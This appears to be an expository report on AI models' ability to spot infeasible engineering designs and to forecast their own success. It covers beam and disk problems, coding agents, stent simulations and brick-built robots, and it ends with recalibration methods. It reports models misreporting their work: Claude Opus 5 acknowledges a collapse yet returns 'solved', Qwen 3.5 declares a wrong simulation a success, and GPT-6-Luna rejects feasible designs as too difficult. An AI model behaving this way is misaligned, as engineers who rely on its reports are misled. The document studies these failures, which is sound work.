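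This precision applies to the problem as the authors understood it. The two spans have different cross-sections, and in standard theory the hinge at the middle support forms in the weaker one. The original problems did not state this rule, and two programs can't reveal the omission if both assume the rule. The problems also did not say that their numbers were exact. If a reader treats them as rounded, every beam in the main test with a margin of 3% or less could be possible. The beams 10% or more beyond the limit stayed impossible in every rounding check.

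### Full answers

The model must calculate four quantities for each beam problem. Three of them, such as the load factor at which the first hinge forms, do not depend on the stated load, so they have valid answers even if the beam can't carry that load. The fourth is the bending moment that remains in the beam after the stated load is applied and removed. If the beam collapses under the load, this quantity doesn't exist. The model must return one status for all four, "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt includes an instruction to choose "cannot solve" if the model can't give a valid answer, but no warning that some problems are impossible.

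For the beam with a load factor of 2.211, Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse limit of 1.701, but still reported a remaining moment of 24.5 kilonewton-metres and the status "solved". Software that reads only the status would use that moment in the next design step.

The main test had 20 impossible and 20 possible beams, and 18 impossible and 18 possible disks. In ten separate questions, the models calculated only the limit. An answer counted as precise if its error was less than half the margin of the corresponding problem.

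| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs rejected (of 38) | Precise limits (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
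| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

A model that can calculate a limit may still fail to reject a design beyond it. Opus 5 calculated all ten limits precisely but rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible beams. No model's median error on the questions about limits exceeded 0.014%, which is about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. These questions were asked separately, so they don't show what a model calculated while answering a full problem.

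The three models at the top of the table also took a second test with smaller margins, down to 0.01%. Across both tests, they rejected 209 of 210 impossible designs and none of the 210 possible ones. For one beam, Opus 5.5 calculated a limit of 1.68934, just below the stated load factor of 1.68951. It explained that the form allowed only one status, chose "cannot solve", and gave the three valid results in its text. It was therefore possible to answer correctly on the same form that Opus 5 filled in wrongly.

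Gemini 4 Argon failed to reject 17 impossible beams. For 15 of them it returned no answer, usually because it reached the 45-minute time limit, so those failures were not approvals. It also gave no answer for 4 of the 20 possible beams.

Yang and Wang chose beams and disks to test whether models would miss more impossible designs when the physical limit was harder to calculate. They expected the limit to be easier to calculate for beams, but Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed more of the beams than the disks.

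### Asking only whether a design is possible

A model might calculate a limit correctly but fail to compare it with the stated load. To test this, Yang and Wang made 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible. They specified that all the numbers were exact and, for the beams, that the hinge forms in the weaker section. They gave several versions of the problems to three models that had missed many flaws in the main test. One version dropped the usual questions and asked only whether the beam could carry the load without collapsing or the disk could reach the speed without bursting.

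Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs when it gave full answers with a single status. When asked a short question about feasibility alone, it rejected all 40 and none of the 40 possible designs. The difference was largest for the ten beams overloaded by only 0.03% or 0.1%. It rejected none of them in full answers and all ten when asked the short question. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested only on beams, accepted 6 of 20 impossible ones in full answers and none when asked the short question.

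By contrast, GPT-6-Luna, which received only the disks, rejected 10 to 13 of the 20 possible disks in its full answers, depending on the version. It often said the reason was that the problem was difficult or had no unique solution. When asked the short question, it rejected none of the possible disks but recognised only 14 of the 20 impossible ones.

Opus 5 could therefore judge feasibility almost perfectly on these designs, although with 40 cases the 95% interval for its rejection rate extends down to about 91%. The short question is also easier in one respect, because it specifies which limit to check. An engineer with a new design may not know which of its many limits matters.

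Another version of the problems added a note to the full questions, stating the limit and whether the load or speed was above or below it. With this note, the three models together rejected 159 of 160 impossible designs in full answers. They may have applied the mechanics or simply responded to the word "above".

### What acceptance reveals about confidence

It is tempting to read "solved" as high confidence that the design is possible. The replies themselves show that this is often wrong. In the main test, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 74 answers that accepted an impossible design. Yang and Wang sorted them with a program that searched the text for the limit:

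- In 27 replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated that the design was beyond its limit or gave a limit below the stated load or speed.
- In 29, the results fitted a changed problem, such as a beam whose hinge forms in the stronger section.
- In 18, there was no sign that the model had checked the limit.

A model that has just written that a beam would collapse presumably doesn't give it a high chance of standing. When the results fit a changed problem, the model could be very confident, and even right, about a different beam from the one in the question. On possible beams, the models' answers followed the weaker section, as the theory requires. They followed the stronger section only when that made an impossible problem solvable.

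The program's sorting is approximate. GPT-6.1 Sol classified a sample of 94 accepted replies from several models without seeing the program's labels, and its classifications matched those labels for 83 replies. No person checked either set of classifications.

The single status "cannot solve" also combines several judgments, since it might mean that the design is impossible, that the calculation is too hard, or that the model is unsure of one of the four numbers. The models never stated a probability that a design could exist, and even the feasibility question allows only a "yes" or a "no", so these results give rates of false approval and false rejection but no calibration error.

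### A penalty for wrong answers

A scoring rule can give acceptance a more definite meaning. In one version of the main test, the prompt set the score at 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". If p is the model's probability of being right, answering scores p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, on average, which is better than 0 only when p is above 0.9. The prompt also stated this threshold. It did not specify whether the four quantities in a beam problem counted as one answer. If they did, and errors were independent, the model would need about a 97.4% probability of getting each quantity right, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.9.

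Eight models received this prompt. The table shows the results without the rule and then with it:

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 → 19 | 18 → 18 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 → 17 | 17 → 18 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 → 18 | 17 → 16 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 → 7 | 9 → 18 | 0 → 0 |
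| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 → 6 | 5 → 18 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 → 14 | 17 → 18 | 0 → 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 → 18 | 12 → 18 | 0 → 23 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 → 20 | 10 → 11 | 18 → 31 |

With so many comparisons, some changes this large could arise by chance. After a correction for this, only Opus 4.8's gain on disks and Haiku 5.5's false rejections of beams remained statistically significant.

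Rejecting a possible design can be a reasonable choice under such a rule. Without the rule, Haiku 5.5 got 14 of its 18 answers on possible beams right, or 78%. At that accuracy, answering every time would lose an average of 1.2 points per problem. If an accepted impossible design counts as a wrong answer and a missing reply as 0, Haiku's total score on the main test rises from −95 without the rule to +12 with it, even though it rejected 23 possible designs. Declining would help Gemini 3.8 Flash less, because it solved all 38 possible designs without the rule.

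With the rule, Opus 5's total rose from −214 to −79, still below the 0 it would get by declining everything. It still accepted 13 of the 20 impossible beams, but it did not state the violation in any of those replies, and 11 of them used the stronger section. Of the 6 beams that are impossible whichever section one uses, Opus 5 rejected 5 with the rule and 1 without it. The rule seems to have stopped most of the self-contradictory answers but not the misreadings, about which the model may have been confident.

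If a model followed such rules exactly, researchers could use them to measure its confidence without asking for a number. A penalty of 3 points makes answering worthwhile above 75% confidence, so a model that answers at that penalty but declines at a penalty of 9 would be between 75% and 90% confident. Yang and Wang used only one penalty, so they could not check whether the models' decisions follow the threshold. Part of the change may come from simply telling the models that they could decline. A correct rejection also earns the same 0 points as giving up, so the rule rewards caution but gives no extra credit for detecting an impossible design.

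### Clearer wording, separate statuses and a Python tool

The original instruction was ambiguous for a beam with three valid answers and one impossible one, so Yang and Wang tried two alternatives with Opus 5 on the same beams. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams. When asked to decline if any quantity had no valid value, it rejected 10. When each quantity had its own status, it rejected 14, each time declining only the remaining moment and getting the other three quantities right. It did not reject any possible beams. The increase from 3 to 10 was statistically significant, but the increase from 10 to 14 was not.

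An obvious explanation is that the model accepts an impossible problem so as not to throw away its valid answers. Yang and Wang derived two predictions from this explanation and wrote them down before running the tests, and both failed for Opus 5:

- Rejecting an impossible disk discards only one valid answer, so separate statuses should recover at most 35% of the missed rejections. They recovered four out of five, and so did the new wording alone.
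- On new beams, asking for three valid quantities as well as the impossible one should lower the rejection rate by at least 30 percentage points. The number of rejections instead rose from 14 to 18 out of 20.

The advantage of separate statuses also did not carry over to the 80 new designs. Of these, Opus 5 rejected four more beams but three fewer disks with separate statuses than with a single status.

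The missing rule about the weaker section was not the main cause either. When the researchers added it to the original prompt and stated that the numbers were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 impossible beams, compared with 0 in a simultaneous run of the original prompt. It accepted the other 15, but stated in 13 of those cases that the load was beyond the limit. Small differences between such runs mean little, since Opus 5 rejected between 0 and 3 of the same 20 beams in four runs with the original prompt.

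Giving Opus 5 a Python tool did not solve the problem either. It rejected none of the impossible beams and 10 of the 18 impossible disks, much as before. In 22 of the 28 cases it accepted, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. For one beam with a load factor of 2.273, it noted that with the weaker section, the beam would collapse at 2.251 and the last question would be "unattainable". It then used the stronger section and returned "solved". Asking for the limit as an extra question had little effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams. It accepted nine, and for six of those it reported on the same form a limit below the stated load factor.

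Yang and Wang suggest that software could send a model a separate feasibility question before accepting a full answer. Their results make this promising for beams and disks, which each have a single calculated limit, but most designs have to satisfy many limits at once.

### Designs with many constraints

Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, studied how to choose parts for a small quadcopter and a wheeled line-following robot. In the simplest method, GPT-5.5 read the requirements and parts catalogues and picked one part of each type. The quadcopter's eight types of part allow over 77 billion combinations, and the wheeled robot's parts allow over 21 trillion.

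The researchers also had GPT-5.5 write the design rules as equations, which a designer corrected before an optimization program searched the catalogues. One rule for the wheeled robot is:

required speed ≤ motor turns per second × wheel diameter × π

For example, a motor that turns a 6-centimetre wheel 5 times per second moves the robot at 0.94 metres per second, so it fails if the robot must reach 1 metre per second. The final equations had 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the wheeled robot. Wilhelm and colleagues checked 30 designs that GPT-5.5 had picked directly and could not verify that any of them was feasible under these equations.

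Failing this check is weaker evidence against a design than a beam being loaded beyond its collapse load. A design can fail because it breaks a rule, but perhaps also because the catalogue lacks a property that the equations need. The designer could also add measured values, such as friction, that GPT-5.5 might have been unable to know when it picked the parts. The answer key depends on judgment too, since changing the assumptions substantially altered which designs counted as feasible. The optimization program guarantees that its own designs satisfy the equations, but showing that the robots work would take a physical test.

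A larger test from Google shows that a design can be mostly correct and still unusable. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. The tasks came with an average of 61 project files, some out of date, and the models had to produce drawings, schedules or calculations like those an engineer would deliver. Leiphone's *91% ≈ 0%？*, a Chinese press report from November 2026, describes the main result.

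For most of the tasks that engineers and AI agents had written together, a program checked each item in the delivered work against a list of constraints, about 30 per task on average. "Hard" constraints concern safety and feasibility, while "soft" ones concern matters such as documentation. The score for an item is:

score = 0.4 × share of constraints met + 0.6 × G × quality

G is 1 if the item meets every hard constraint and 0 if it breaks any. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and often measures how much cheaper the design is than a plain one that follows the rules. A design that meets 27 of 30 constraints, including all the hard ones, and has a quality of 0.5 scores 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. Another design meets 29 of 30 but breaks a hard constraint, the clearance around a fire sprinkler, so its G is 0 and it scores only 0.39.

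Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, had the best overall score, 50.6%. On the jointly written tasks, its items met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. Taking 91% as the chance that an item was safe and feasible would therefore overestimate it by about 50 percentage points. If an item had 30 independent constraints and a 91% chance of meeting each one, it would have only a 6% chance of meeting them all. The observed 41.3% is higher, but it excludes soft constraints, and errors probably tend to occur together.

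Under this formula, an item that meets 91% of its constraints but breaks a hard one still scores 36%, although Leiphone's headline equates 91% with zero. Two tasks are stricter. They ask for the routes of cable trays, power lines, water pipes and sprinklers above a building's equipment, and a single serious collision reduces the score to zero. Leiphone also explains why such errors are hard to repair one at a time. A narrower cooling pipe saves material but resists the flow more, so it may need a stronger pump, which can cost more than the material saved.

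Han and colleagues kept making the jointly written tasks harder until an agent running Claude Opus 5 no longer did well on them, and experts then made some harder still. The 41.3% therefore does not estimate how often Opus 5.5's designs would be usable in ordinary engineering work. Scores on the same task also differed by an average of 15 points over three runs. The researchers graded the delivered files, not the models' confidence in them. To measure calibration, they would have to ask the models for the probability that each item meets every hard constraint before the program checks it.

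## Agents' forecasts for their own designs, tested by running or building them

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a simulator. It can produce a design and state the chance that the design will work. Researchers can then check the forecast by running the software, or by simulating or building the machine.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

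Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to forecast their success on 100 programming tasks. In each task, an agent had to write a patch (a set of changes to an existing program) that passed the task's tests. A second agent running on the same model made the forecasts. It could read the program's files but not run them. It made a forecast before the work began, using only the task description and the existing code, then more as the work progressed, and another for the finished patch. In a variant of this last step, the researchers prompted the agent to search for bugs first.

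| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex: average forecast / AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: average forecast / AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: average forecast / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| Finished patch | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
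| Finished patch, after a search for bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished patches an average 77% chance of working, but only 22% of them worked. Its forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. The best Brier score at either stage, where lower is better, was 0.26, for Claude Opus 4.5 after a search for bugs. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the model's 27% success rate would have scored about 0.20.

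Reading the finished patch did not clearly improve the forecasts. For all three models, AUROC was lower for forecasts made after reading the patch than for those made before the work, but each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the differences could be due to chance. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The forecast before the work was 45%, mainly because the agent would need to know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. The finished patch looked sound, and the forecast rose to 82%, but the patch failed. A finished design gives a definite answer to each open question, and a reviewer can easily overlook that an answer was a guess.

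Agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was 10 percentage points below its success rate, although the paper's abstract describes all the results as overconfident. Its average forecast for the finished patches was back up to 61%. The prompts may explain part of this rise, because the one used during the work mentioned signs of confusion and the standard one used at the end did not.

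*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate under three different ways of asking for it. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. This can't be the whole explanation, since the coding forecasts were far too high before work began. Favouritism towards a model's own patches doesn't explain the problem either. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and all these ratings were too high.

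### Asking for a search for bugs

Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their average forecast by 12 to 15 points. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, because the agents looked at more of the code. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return a new type of book identifier. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working because the patch added the identifier to the list of data to fetch. The reviewer that searched for bugs gave it a 25% chance after finding that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the reply.

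However, the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, which is almost the same effect as subtracting a constant from every forecast. The other two models' forecasts fell more for failing patches than for working ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude, but neither difference is statistically significant.

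Asking several models would have done little to catch wrong predictions. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Forecasts from a description alone

In *Blind Spots*, three models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. The prompt asked for a single number, and the researchers averaged five replies. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, so they could compare its forecast with its success rate on that task. Adding the published gaps to the success rates gives these average forecasts:

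| Model | Easier tasks: forecast / success rate | Harder tasks: forecast / success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 77% / 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 56% / 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 63% / 22% |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks by nearly as much as their success rates fell, but their forecasts were too high for both the easier and the harder tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier tasks, close to the 0.20 it would have got by forecasting 73% every time. The two small models did much worse than the same kind of constant forecast.

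A task's description can show how hard the task is without showing whether a particular model can do it. For a task about secure network connections, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success from the description, then succeeded in one of 32 attempts. When it later read the logs of those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. Its forecast was far closer to the actual success rate than its later reviews were.

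Such reviews can still help choose among attempts. For each of the easier tasks, the models rated all 32 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts. A randomly chosen attempt had a 42% chance of being right. The attempt Qwen3.5-9B rated highest was right 54% of the time, and the one GLM-5.2 rated highest was right 65% of the time. A perfect judge would have reached 85%.

The forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected in mathematics show the same combination of poor calibration and useful ranking. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for 87 open conjectures implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled only 9. Its success rate generally rose with the forecast:

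| Forecast | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 69% | 61 | 3 (5%) |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model often treated a promising reduction of a problem to a simpler one as almost a complete proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance, then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. An engineer might make a similar mistake by considering a machine almost finished when nobody knows how to make the last part.

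### Predicting the result of a simulation

In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), agents designed computer hardware and predicted how well each design would perform, with a range of uncertainty, before a simulator measured it. Depending on the agent, the median error was 81% to 99% of the measured value, and 0% to 22% of the ranges contained that value. Some designs ran correctly but performed worse than the baseline the agent had expected them to beat.

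Predictions can be much more accurate when an agent starts from a detailed simulation of a similar design. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. Expanding it with a balloon inside the vessel strains the metal most at the bends in the zigzag struts. Magnesium tolerates less strain than the metals in permanent stents, so the agent had to reduce the strain there.

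The score, Q, summarizes the strain at the stent's 60 bends. The researchers' program splits the simulated metal into about 37,000 elements and averages the strain in the five most strained elements at each bend. Q is the 90th percentile of these 60 averages, so only six bends have more strain than Q. A lower Q is better, and the original design had a Q of 0.160. The redesigned stent also had to stay at least 21.249 mm wide inside and shorten by no more than 1.3605 mm when expanded.

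GPT-6 Astra had the full results for the original design and could simulate 14 new ones, in rounds of up to three. With each design it predicted Q, the width, the shortening and the most strained bends. The first round gave these results:

| Design | Q: predicted / simulated | Inner width in mm: predicted / simulated | Shortening in mm: predicted / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer straight sections | 0.146 / 0.136 | 21.222 / 21.185 | 1.24 / 1.15 |
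| Wider tips at the bends | 0.148 / 0.167 | 21.251 / 21.296 | 1.30 / 1.43 |
| Reshaped edges at the bends | 0.141 / 0.121 | 21.239 / 21.272 | 1.33 / 1.44 |

GPT-6 Astra's predictions put the three designs in the right order and missed Q by 7% to 16%. They were less reliable about whether a design would be acceptable. The model correctly predicted that the first design would be too narrow. It expected the second to meet both limits, but that design shortened too much. It expected the third to be too narrow, but that design had an acceptable width and shortened too much.

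Some of this error was unavoidable. When Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four designs in software with almost no change, Q changed by up to 0.003, and one design went from meeting the shortening limit to breaking it. Even an excellent forecaster could not be confident about whether a design this close to a limit would meet it.

### Smaller errors and persistent optimism

The agent's errors in predicting Q fell from 0.010–0.020 in the first round to at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. The best design reached a Q of 0.1085, 32% below the original. The designs also changed less in later rounds, which made them easier to predict, so the smaller errors may not mean that the agent learned to forecast. In the first round, predicting the original score for every design would have given an average error of 0.023, compared with the agent's 0.016. In the last two rounds, no edge of a bend moved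 by more than 0.04 mm, so repeating the latest score might have worked about as well as the agent's predictions.

A simpler problem, a single bend described by four numbers, provides better evidence of learning. In seven of the nine complete sessions with various models, the prediction error fell from 6–100% of the starting value in the first round to 0.1–7% in the last. By then, the models were about as accurate as a standard statistical method designed for such predictions, which had errors of 2–9% in its later steps.

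The stent predictions stayed optimistic even as they became more accurate. Of the 14 predictions, 12 were too optimistic, meaning lower than the simulated Q, including all 11 made after the first round. Random differences between simulations can explain small errors, but those errors would not usually all go the same way. One possible reason for the bias is that the agent submitted the designs it rated highest, which were more likely to be ones it had overestimated. A user could correct for a steady bias like this by adding a small amount to each predicted Q.

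### Shuffled results and a second model

To test whether the agent used the simulations or predicted a stent's behavior from general knowledge alone, Starostina and colleagues replayed its session up to the end of a round and let it continue four times. Two continuations received the real results. The other two received results in which the researchers had swapped the strains among similar bends, so the values looked plausible but were assigned to the wrong bends.

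After the first round, each pair of continuations produced six designs and named the three bends it expected to be most strained in each design. With the real results, 12 of the 18 named bends were among the five that the simulation had found most strained. With the swapped results, 1 of the 18 was among those five, and 14 were among the five that the false data showed as most strained. The predictions therefore depended heavily on the results the model was given.

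Nobody simulated these designs, so this doesn't show that the predictions were right. In the real first round, only 2 of the 9 bends that GPT-6 Astra named were among the three most strained in their design. The simulation holds the stent at three artificial supports. Their positions changed slightly from one design to the next, which moved the strain, so the location of the strain in one design was only a rough guide to its location in the next.

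The swapped results also affected the designs. Late in the session, only the two continuations with real data adjusted the bends that were actually most strained. However, the main reinforcement did not follow the false data, and two continuations of each kind are too few for a statistical test.

All these results come from a simplified simulation that omits crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto the balloon. The researchers had one of the agent's earlier designs checked in a more detailed model, which includes crimping and damage to the metal and uses a different magnesium alloy. That design's Q was 25% lower than the original's in the simplified simulation. In the detailed model, the same percentile of the strains was 14% lower than the original's, and the maximum damage at full expansion was 63% lower.

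The improvement also appeared in the second model, but the new design had drawbacks that Q does not measure. It needed about 16% more force to crimp, and some of its tips touched when it was fully squeezed. Damage severe enough to start failure affected 8.6% of the metal, up from 7.0%. Nobody built the stent, so the detailed model could be wrong as well.

A weak model can also set up the wrong simulation. In a separate test, models had to write a whole simulation study of a metal bar. In three of its nine sessions, Qwen 3.5 accepted a simulation that ran but simulated something else, such as a bar with no pulling force on it, and reported success. An engineer who saw only the final report would have mistaken the result for evidence that the design worked.

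### When a simulator's approval is the forecast

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated designs by building them. Agents designed small robots from plastic bricks, gears and motors, sometimes with a 3D-printed part, and wrote a fixed program of timed motor commands for each. Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a ramp, a gap or a hanging cord, at one of three difficulty levels. A design passed in simulation if it crossed from the planned start, from a start 1 mm to the side, and with its commands 50 milliseconds late.

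The agents gave no probabilities, so a pass in simulation stands in for a confident forecast that the robot will work. The researchers built every design that passed and tested each robot on a real course, allowing up to three tries. A design counted as working if its robot crossed the course once.

The first simulator used public data about the parts. Of the 15 designs that passed in it, none crossed the real course in 44 tries. If each of these designs had had a 20% chance of working, the probability that all 15 would fail would have been only 3.5%. In the real tests, tyres slipped, long frames sagged and gears came apart. The public data also led to some large errors. For example, the simulator assumed that one type of pin could resist a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the real pin could resist only about 4.5.

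Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. At its request, the researchers took simple measurements, such as the angle at which a car slides down a tilted board. It also compared videos of the real robots with their simulations at matching times and added missing effects, including joints that come apart under load and a battery whose voltage drops. The new simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 that Claude had not used to fit the simulator.

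The agents then produced new designs with the fitted simulator, and 57 of the 86 that passed also worked when built, or 66%:

| Level | Simulated passes built | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| 3 (hardest) | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| Levels 1 and 2 together | 67 | 49 (73%) |

The rise from 0% to 66% is too large to be luck, but it does not measure the effect of the better simulator alone, because the two groups contain different designs. The 66% is lower than the 9 in 10 from the filmed runs, which were not a fully independent test because Opus 5.5 used them to help decide which changes to keep. Agents searching for designs that pass may also find ones that pass because of the simulator's remaining errors.

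Robots apparently tended to succeed repeatedly or fail repeatedly, so most failures were not just bad luck on a single try. At the two easier levels, 68% of tries succeeded. If tries had been independent, each with that chance of success, about 97% of the robots would have crossed at least once in three tries, but only 73% did. The consistency could come from the design or from the way someone assembled it, since the researchers built each design only once.

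The main test cannot reveal false rejections because the researchers did not build designs that failed in simulation. A smaller test gives some evidence about false rejections. Each of the four agents designed one robot to cross all ten easy obstacles, and the researchers tested each robot on the real versions of all ten. The simulator correctly predicted the total of 19 crossings out of 40. However, two robots crossed more obstacles than predicted and two crossed fewer, so the simulator wrongly rejected at least two crossings and wrongly approved at least two.

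### Redesign after a physical failure

At the two easier levels, 18 robots passed in simulation but failed on the real course. Nehme and colleagues sent videos of each failure to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent recorded what had gone wrong and could make a small change to its copy of the simulator, but only if the change made the failed design fail in simulation too. It also had to produce a new design that passed in at least three of five simulations with varied conditions.

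In one case, a robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, which reproduced the failure. It then replaced the wheels with slowly driven rotating legs, and the new robot crossed the bumps.

After one round of redesign, the number of failures fell from 18 to 5, and the share of cases that worked rose from 73% to 93%. This does not mean that a simulated pass became 93% reliable. The agents found acceptable redesigns for 17 of the 18 failures, and 13 of these worked when built, or 76%. That is about the same as the 73% for first designs. In fact, if every failed robot simply had a second attempt with the original 73% chance, the final success rate would be:

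0.73 + 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.93

The videos may still have helped a lot. Obstacles that defeat a first design are probably harder than average, so a second attempt without videos might succeed much less than 73% of the time. To test this, some agents would have to redesign after learning only that their robot had failed. The researchers also did not separate the effect of watching the failure from that of changing the simulator.

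### Text, simulation and physical tests compared

The coding, stent and robot results come from very different tasks, so their success rates don't show which kind of evidence is best. RoboBuilder allows a closer comparison, because its agents worked on related problems with different amounts of feedback. In one test, each of the four models wrote a single design for each of the 30 tasks without a simulator. Only 5 of the 120 designs passed in simulation, compared with 86 of 120 when the agents used repeated simulations.

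Meeting written requirements was also a weak predictor of success. In an exploratory version of the task in which one robot had to handle all ten obstacles, agents listed measurable requirements, such as ground clearance and reach, and the software simulated only designs that met all of them. Of these designs, 76% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's failed in simulation. The requirements presumably left out something that mattered, and a reviewer who checked only the requirements would have approved all the failed designs.

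Simulation can expose such omissions only if the simulator includes the relevant physics. The first robot simulator modeled joints and grip much too favorably, and running it more often would not have corrected that. Physical failures provided the missing information. Even with the fitted simulator, a simulated pass was much weaker evidence of real success on a hard obstacle than on an easy one, so a single success rate for all simulated passes would mislead an engineer.

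Simple features of a design may help to refine such a forecast. Among the 86 robots that passed in simulation, ranking those with fewer pieces as more likely to succeed on the real course gives an AUROC of 0.67. Harder obstacles may have needed larger robots, which would explain part of this result. Counting pieces takes almost no time, whereas the researchers estimate that a typical robot with 114 pieces takes about 80 minutes to assemble and another half hour to repair, test and film.

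## Training, recalibrating and acting on predicted probabilities

A forecaster that ranks designs well but gives them the wrong probabilities is often easy to correct. For example, 66% of the robots that passed in simulation also crossed the real course, so an engineer can give the next robot that passes in simulation a 66% chance of crossing it too. Correcting a model's stated probabilities takes a formula and enough past results to fit it. Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities.

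### Adjusting probabilities afterwards

Two standard methods of post-hoc recalibration adjust the odds of success. Temperature scaling raises the odds to a power:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Temperature scaling divides the log odds of each forecast by a number T, which an analyst chooses to give the best log score on past forecasts with known results. If T is 2, a forecast of 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3), and a forecast of 10% becomes 25%. Values of T above 1 move forecasts towards 50%, and values below 1 move them away from it.

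Temperature scaling can't move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested estimated at least a 50% chance of settling each conjecture but settled only 10% of them, so no temperature could bring its Brier score below 0.25.

Platt scaling can make that correction because it adds a multiplier, k:

new odds = k × (old odds)^a

If a is 0.5 and k is 1/3, a forecast of 90% becomes 50%, and a forecast of 50% becomes 25%. Analysts usually fit a and k by logistic regression.

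Both formulas are strictly increasing when a is positive, so if one pump had a higher probability than another before the adjustment, it still has a higher one afterwards. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so neither formula can change it. If a model gives a sound pump and a leaking pump 60% each, their probabilities will still be equal after the adjustment.

The past results have to come from similar designs, and there must be enough of them. If 10 of a manufacturer's 30 prototypes worked, the standard error of that success rate alone is about 9 percentage points. When only the base rate has changed and the evidence is as informative as before, a simpler correction is enough:

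corrected odds = stated odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

When the base rate drops from 50% to 9%, this formula gives the fall from 70% to 19% described earlier. But the analyst has to know the new base rate to use it.

### Training with a scoring rule

Past results can also serve as training data. Suppose the model's evidence gives a design a probability p of working, and the model states s. Its expected Brier score is:

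p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

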